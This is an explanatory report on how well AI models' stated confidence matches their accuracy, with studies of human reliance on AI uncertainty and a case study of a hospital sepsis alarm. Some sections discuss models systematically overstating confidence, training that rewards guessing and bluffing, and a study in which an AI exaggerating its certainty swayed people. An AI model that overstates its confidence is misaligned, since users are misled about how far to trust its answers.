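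The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, including commercial ones that hide their token probabilities, so most studies use it. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from their training text how people talk about confidence, which is different from learning how often confident people are right.

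None of the three measures of confidence is best everywhere. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that stated numbers were often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that token probabilities were better calibrated on a general-knowledge test in African languages, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.429, compared with 0.561 for stated numbers. In English the two were about equal.

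Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make token probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer must be C", the model gives the token C a very high probability, whether or not C is correct. In Welch and colleagues' tests of models that take images as well as text, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among repeated answers remained a reliable measure of confidence and often became more reliable.

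### A hundred open problems

Models may have seen the answers to standard test questions during training. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, avoided this problem by using mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled. On 12 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with the tools of calculus. The model estimated that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one. Copies of the model then worked on the conjectures for about three weeks, with access to published papers and computing tools.

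The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, although it had described five of those as open. Three had no clear true-or-false form, and the researchers left a condition out of their wording of two others. For the remaining 87, the model's mean probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Solved | Share solved |
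|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Weighting the gap in each band by its number of problems gives the ECE:

(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513

The stated probabilities were too high in every band, so the bands' errors don't cancel out, and the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the mean forecast minus the share solved.

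The Brier score was 0.351. Giving every problem a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and giving every problem the true rate of 9 in 87 would have scored 0.093. Murphy's decomposition, applied to the five bands, gives a reliability term of 0.267, a resolution term of 0.010 and an uncertainty term of 0.093. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.350, so nearly all of the excess over 0.093 comes from miscalibration.

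The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. Pairing each of the 9 solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the model gave the solved problem the higher probability in about 501 of them, counting ties as half. A mathematician deciding which problems to give the model needs only the ranking of the problems by probability. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). Dividing every probability by six would lower the expected number of solutions to about nine without changing the ranking, but only a new set of problems could show whether six is the right divisor.

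The evidence that the ranking is useful is much weaker than the evidence of overconfidence. It rests on nine successes, some of them closely related. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for related problems in an analysis of all 92 that were open at the start, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also could not show that the model spent similar effort on each problem. If it worked longer on the ones it had rated highly, that alone could have raised the AUROC.

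The study covers one model and one field, and the model chose the problems. A calibrated forecaster would solve about 60% of the problems it rated at 60% even if it had chosen them itself, so the selection doesn't explain the gap. But the results don't cover probabilities below 50% or problems chosen by mathematicians. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible partial step as nearly a full proof. The problem it rated at 90%, for example, reduced to a set of inequalities that it never proved.

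### What a checked proof verifies

The nine solutions come with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, however the model found the proof. The proof for the one problem that the model had given only a 50% chance is therefore as sound as the rest. Lean can check each proof individually, whereas judging a rain forecast almost always takes more than one outcome.

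Lean's mathematics library lacks parts of geometric analysis, so several of the proofs assume certain geometric results. Lean does not check these assumptions, so someone has to confirm them separately.

The formal statement may also differ from the one mathematicians had in mind. One excluded problem concerned whether any surface satisfying a certain equation must have a simple quadratic form. The researchers' wording allowed a parameter in the equation to be zero, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0. The model used a non-quadratic surface to prove that the statement was false as written. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the intended problem remained open.

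To catch mismatches, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original wording. This check found a missing condition in an earlier draft of a different proof. It missed the fault in the statement about the quadratic surface, presumably because the fault was already in the English wording.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so checking only its final answer gives less assurance than checking a proof. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) therefore required models to write proofs in a simple logical language that a program could check. The models often included faulty steps that they rejected when asked about them separately.

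### Questions with known answers

Stated confidence is much better calibrated on some ordinary questions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. These included puzzles about physical objects, precise calculations, questions asking for a particular word from a well-known book, and questions that were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Ten models scored better than that and five worse.

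The table compares some of their results with those of the conjecture study. The last column gives the skill score relative to always stating one's own overall success rate.

| Who answered | Correct | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
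| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on the conjectures | 10% | 0.513 | 0.351 | −2.78 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Claude, but Claude's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right, so the two tied on the Brier score. The volunteer was less accurate than either model, but the volunteer's confidence was the most informative of all. This was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

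Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models with six others. Across all their tests, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. In one test, LifeEval, the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached, then give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers scored each answer against the true probability from US life tables. The mean expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. Both groups guessed ages about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage came from more accurate probabilities.

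The models were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy. When a guess had to be within one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, but they were right 9.6% of the time. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and were right 92.0% of the time. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect, and people show it too. The conjecture study fits the pattern, since its problems were harder than any test question. So does *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which some AI agents predicted a 77% success rate but completed 22% of their tasks.

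Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points on medical questions. On one of the tests, the model stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers, so its confidence gives a doctor little help in deciding which answers to check.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was similarly clustered, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. When Fable 5 stated confidence of 90% or more, its mean confidence was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. When it stated 80–89%, it was right 65% of the time, though that figure is based on only 20 answers.

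### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models did better on LifeEval, and *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same across six sets of questions. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same underlying models, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. One reasoning model answered fewer factual questions correctly than its ordinary counterpart, 57% against 64%, but still had the lower ECE. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and it worsened when the researchers removed passages in which the model considered alternatives or backtracked.

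Other studies found that more reasoning made overconfidence worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that several models became more overconfident with greater reasoning effort, especially on questions they got wrong. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in statements about the climate. Its overestimate grew from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning limit rose from zero to 384 tokens.

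Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning widened the ranges relative to the estimates, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often.

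These studies measured different things, which explains part of the conflict. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared separately trained models, so the training could matter as much as the length of the reasoning. Mei and colleagues varied the effort within each model, but confidence on wrong answers can rise even when calibration improves. For example, a model might get 40 questions wrong, stating 50% confidence on 20 of them and 90% on the other 20. If more reasoning corrects the 20 answers given at 50%, mean confidence on the remaining errors rises from 70% to 90%, even though the model makes fewer errors.

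Results also differ between models tested the same way. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.483 before solving to 0.286 after, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.341 to 0.472. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that Claude models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks, while most OpenAI models became slightly better at telling success from failure. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tested models on questions about videos, concluded that the benefit of reasoning depends on how developers trained it. The number of reasoning tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether a user should trust a model's stated confidence.

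### Why models overstate their confidence

One proposed cause of overconfidence is that tests and training reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, a blind guess on a question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove this advantage. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, attribute part of models' overconfidence to such incentives, citing earlier work by Adam Kalai and colleagues. Developers similarly train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that models trained this way are systematically overconfident. The reward is the same whether a model states 30% or 99% confidence, so it does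 not encourage accurate estimates.

Another proposed cause is training on human preferences, in which people compare replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they like. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer assured replies, this training will teach models to sound assured. Mei and colleagues add that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated after its initial training on text, because that training uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. Preference training does not use one, so nothing keeps the probabilities accurate.

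Neither incentive explains why models are underconfident on easy questions. Michael and colleagues think this is because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that always stated 70% confidence would be overconfident on questions it gets right 10% of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95% of the time, even if nothing in its training rewarded bluffing.

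### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For a question with two possible answers, this is the same as changing the odds:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, states 90% confidence each time and is right on 75. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of those odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. The Brier score on these questions falls from 0.21 to 0.1875. Engineers choose T using questions kept out of training, usually by finding the value that gives the best logarithmic score, and then apply it to new answers.

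| Original probability | After scaling with T = 2 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% |

The order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC does too. Accuracy is also unchanged, because the same answer still has the highest probability.

A single T cannot correct every kind of error. Temperature scaling moves two-way probabilities towards 50% or away from it, but never across it. The conjecture study's probabilities were all at least 50%, while the model solved about 10% of the problems. At best, changing T could bring every forecast down to 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25. A correction that also shifts the odds could achieve a lower score. On LifeEval, a T that lowered confidence on the hard questions would worsen the underconfidence on the easy ones.

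Conformal prediction can correct ranges in a similar way. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of their questions and divided the error in each estimate by the width of the model's stated range. Suppose 95% of the errors are no more than three times the width. If the model then estimates 20% with a range from 18% to 22%, the corrected range extends 12 points either way, from 8% to 32%. Most of the corrected ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time. As with photographs, the guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble those set aside.

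### What calibration training teaches

Developers can also build calibration into the training reward. A common formula, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested on a small reasoning model, is

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. Because the second term is the Brier score, an accurate c earns the highest expected reward.

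This training lowered the ECE but did not improve the AUROC. Before training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated confidence below 50% on fewer than one in twenty answers. Reward can reinforce only numbers that a model produces, so low confidence remained rare. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. When Wang and colleagues first trained the model on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved for all five training methods they tried.

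Yax and colleagues trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 when they asked the models before this training, and 0.73 after it. Part of that gain may come from the change of method, since they read the trained models' predictions from the network's internal activity instead of asking for a number.

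The trained predictions followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to those in the training data. On other subjects, they followed how concentrated the model's answers were:

consistency = 1 − H / log₂ M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its consistency is 0.88, although it would almost never answer correctly. A prediction based on consistency would be high, and would fail on exactly the kind of error that a user most needs to catch.

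Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on new arithmetic questions. On questions about medicine or general science, their predictions tracked how consistent their answers were rather than how accurate. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one, so nothing inside the model distinguishes the two. They tested only small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger ones might do better. But if the explanation is right, detecting confident errors on unfamiliar subjects will require something outside the model, such as an answer key or a proof checker.

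## What people make of an AI's stated uncertainty

A probability attached to an AI's answer is useful only if it reaches the person reading the answer and improves what that person does. The reader has to understand the number, trust it to the right degree, and make a better decision because of it. Suppose the builder described earlier hears that the chance of rain is 30%. The builder understands the forecast if they take it to mean that rain falls on about 30 of 100 such days, and trusts it to the right degree if they rely on it as far as the forecaster's record justifies. The decision is better if the builder loses less money as a result. Understanding and trust do not guarantee a better decision, because a builder who has both may still leave the site open when rain seems unlikely, even though covering it saves money on average whenever the chance is above 20%.

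*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. People may rely on a system that does not deserve it, so experiments need to measure both how good the advice was and how often people took it.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o. For multiple choice, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They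 picked about 350 questions per model, spread across high and low confidence. The models answered 50% to 63% of these correctly.

The 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct without seeing the model's probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' default explanations. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

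| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, but very little reached the readers, who did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Knowing the subject did not seem to help. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error was about 0.29 both for readers who rated their knowledge of a topic highly and for those who did not.

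These older models answered without written reasoning. Since reasoning can make token probabilities less informative, the gap may be different for current models.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in which the researchers had varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length (long, short or only the statement of confidence). For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

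As intended, readers thought answers worded "not sure" were the least likely to be right and those worded "sure" the most likely. But they also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, even though the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The mean AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make the problem worse, because people tend to prefer longer explanations and models learn to write them.

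The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, they set two cut-offs on the model's probability p:

- "not sure" if p is at or below the lower cut-off
- "somewhat sure" if p is between them
- "sure" if p is above the upper one

They then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to follow this rule. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. The result did not depend much on the exact cut-offs. But this was a simulation, and nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording was consistently informative. People who used such a system might learn to rely on its wording more.

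Even with matched wording, participants did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If a model gives its answer a 40% chance of being right, the other three options average 20% each, so the doubtful answer is still the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the subject. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person has other knowledge or can look the answer up, ask someone else or decline to answer.

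### Five conditions, one AI

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether information about an AI's performance improves decisions. Their 272 participants judged whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone. The other four saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time, either with no further information or with one of three figures:

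- its overall accuracy of 80%
- its confidence in the prediction
- its accuracy for similar people, alongside the overall 80%

The researchers calculated the AI's accuracy for similar people by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right for the relevant group, for example 82.5%.

The table shows the odds of following the AI relative to people who saw only the prediction, so 2 means the odds were twice as high. Scores are "low" below 80% and "high" above it.

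| Participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following when AI is right | When AI is wrong, low score | When AI is wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

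Knowing the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve people's decisions. The figure is the same for every prediction, like forecaster A's constant 31%, so people cannot use it to tell which of the 40 predictions to reject. Knowing it made people follow the AI more often, but someone who followed every prediction would score only 80%.

The two groups with information about the individual case did significantly better than people working alone, by one or two correct decisions in 40. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The researchers recruited the people working alone separately, so the comparison with them was not randomised.

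*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which some of the same researchers apply these results to medicine, recommends showing doctors how an AI performed on similar past cases. It describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results do not support that. People who saw a high accuracy for similar cases were more likely to follow a wrong prediction than people who saw no figure. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw a high confidence score, but that difference was not significant. Overall, a plain confidence score improved decisions at least as much as the accuracy for similar cases did.

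Some groups in the study made better decisions than others, but the groups gave similar answers to questions such as whether they knew how the AI made its suggestions. These self-ratings may miss real differences in understanding. Participants also found out the right answer after every decision, so they could learn from experience how much to rely on a score. A lender or a doctor may wait months for such feedback, or never receive it.

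### Words and numbers

Chatbots more often call something "likely" than give it a 70% chance. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites psychological research showing that people often find words more natural, though numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. The paper also reports that a model trained to hedge in words and one trained to give numbers expressed their uncertainty about equally well. Developers therefore don't need to choose words on the assumption that models are worse at using numbers.

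People attach different probabilities to the same words for uncertainty. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions and compared the results with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of human readers. The models generally gave higher probabilities than people did, with the largest difference for "possible". If a model uses "possible" for a 50% chance and a reader takes it to mean 35%, the reader will underestimate the risk even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. This example assumes that models use words the same way they interpret them, which the study did not test.

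A number removes this ambiguity, but readers may still misjudge how reliable the number is. In Behzad and colleagues' study, a high confidence score nearly tripled the odds that people would follow a wrong prediction. That study tested only numbers, and the one by Steyvers and colleagues tested only words, so neither can show which works better. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to give one group the uncertainty in words and another group the same uncertainty in numbers, then measure both groups' decisions.

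### Showing people prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a randomised trial with 450 people. The three tasks were naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 always saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets of varying length. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often.

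People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with fixed lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. A less efficient method, which raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77, lowered accuracy in the emotion task to 56.9%, mainly because it produced fewer single-label sets.

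People with conformal sets also did better than people working alone, but not always better than the model. In the emotion task, the model's top choice was right 67.2% of the time, so always accepting it would have beaten the average participant. The model also beat people with sets at classifying names. In the photograph task, people with sets beat the model overall, but sets tended to make them worse at recognising objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries.

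Participants knew how often the sets contained the right label, and they chose a label from the set about that often. For emotions, both figures were 92%. Good judgement would mean ignoring the set on the comments where it lacked the right label. The matching figures don't show whether participants did this, because someone who ignored the set on a random 8% of comments would produce the same result.

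*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) included a group that saw only the model's top choice, which Cresswell and colleagues did not test. On easy images, people with prediction sets were no more accurate than people who saw the top choice or a fixed list, and were sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small, but the guarantee behind them may fail on such images.

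Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, question how such a guarantee relates to what decision-makers want. For the builder, a set that includes every outcome with a probability of at least 15% will be {rain, dry} whether the chance of rain is 16% or 60%. The builder should leave the site open at 16% and cover it at 60%. A calibrated probability would distinguish these cases, but the set does not.

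### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Admitting uncertainty seems to make an AI less appealing. In an experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people rated the AI as more useful when it expressed high confidence, and were more likely to accept its advice even when that advice was wrong. They also rated it as more useful when its confidence was well calibrated. Needlessly low confidence led people to reject correct advice, so hedging every answer would not solve the problem.

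Showing uncertainty does not always make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments, on the relations stated within an answer, and on the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves. This is risky when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because nothing then prompts people to check it.

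In an experiment described in Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, people made better decisions when an AI's numbers were less accurate. They answered questions, such as whether the Mona Lisa is a Renaissance or a Romantic painting, and then saw the AI's prediction before giving a final answer.

An AI that exaggerates its confidence could lead people to better decisions if they give too little weight to advice. Suppose someone starts at 50% and moves a third of the way towards whatever the AI states. If the AI's actual estimate is 70% and it says so, that person moves to about 57%, but if it falsely states 100%, they move to about 67%, which is closer to 70%. If acting is worthwhile above 60%, only the exaggeration leads to the right decision. But it would mislead anyone who accepted the stated number, and a designer cannot count on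 every user discounting by the same amount.

### Wrong advice without a warning

In July 2026, news reports such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* described people who gave AI advice far too much weight. The reports were based on *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

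In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people who could consult it only 3%. In another, which also asked about confidence, people averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answers when they already had the right ones or would have worked them out.

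In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so answering paid on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI answered 17% of questions correctly and declined about 2%, which amounts to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI also guessed too often, but lost only about 8 cents. These payments and penalties made people consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately when they had access to it. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people still rarely declined.

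These results show how people respond to wrong answers, not how AI affects accuracy in general. Newer models often answered most of the six questions correctly. A person who has found AI right about three quarters of the time might reasonably report a confidence of 76 if they did not know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. The mistake was not recognising that these questions were different, and the answers gave people little help in doing so. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people stop declining to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

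AI advice can lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on a 440-person experiment in which people became less confident when AI advice disagreed with their own judgement, especially if they rejected the advice. Many of the film questions were about details that participants could not remember, so the AI was often supplying missing information rather than contradicting them, which may explain the difference.

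### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets disclosure duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider must state in the instructions for use the accuracy to expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

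These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The date for systems in listed uses such as employment and education moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new dates come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, and the original dates from a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

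The Act does not expressly require a system to give a probability with each prediction, or to calibrate any probability it gives. Article 13 says that users must be able to interpret a system's output, and a regulator might decide that some systems need to show the uncertainty of each prediction to meet that standard. But the accuracy figure that the Act names is most similar to the overall accuracy figure of 80% that failed to improve decisions in Behzad and colleagues' study. Such a figure can help a hospital choose between two products, but it gives a doctor little help in deciding which alerts to doubt. The instructions also go to the organisation using the system, so the patient or job applicant may never see them.

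## A hospital sepsis alarm and the difficulty of checking it in use

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had properly tested it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis or another illness. Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, built the model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient about every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

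### The first version

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model, released in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found only 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The alarm went off in 6,971 of those stays, and 843 of these patients (12%) had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, about two thirds of the total. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alarm added little to what doctors were already doing.

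Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it.

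Other hospitals had similar results. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a meta-analysis that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted decision trees, as did both winning entries in the birth-prediction contest. Each hospital can retrain version 2 on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

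These counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and did better than version 1 at every site.

### Why most alarms are false

Even with this better discrimination, at least 74% of alarms were false at every site. The table shows results when each site sets its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alarm does not go off.

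| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The 13% at Michigan follows from three other numbers: the base rate of 4.1%, the 60% of cases caught and the specificity of 83%. Out of 10,000 visits, 410 involve sepsis and 9,590 do not. The alarm goes off for 60% of the 410, which is 246 patients. It also goes off for 17% of the 9,590, which is about 1,630 patients. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

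246 / (246 + 1,630) = 13%.

The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one patient who has sepsis with one who does not. In the hospital, there are 23 patients without sepsis for each patient with it, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. If 20% of patients had sepsis, 47% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four sites, but a larger share of Oregon's alarms were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. For half of Michigan's alarms to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 83% to 97.4%.

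An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having. By the same reasoning as for the builder and the rain, checking every flagged patient at Michigan is worthwhile if missing a case is at least seven times as bad as checking a patient unnecessarily. Many doctors would put the ratio higher. But each false alarm makes staff more likely to ignore the next one, a problem known as alert fatigue, so false alarms do more harm the more often they occur.

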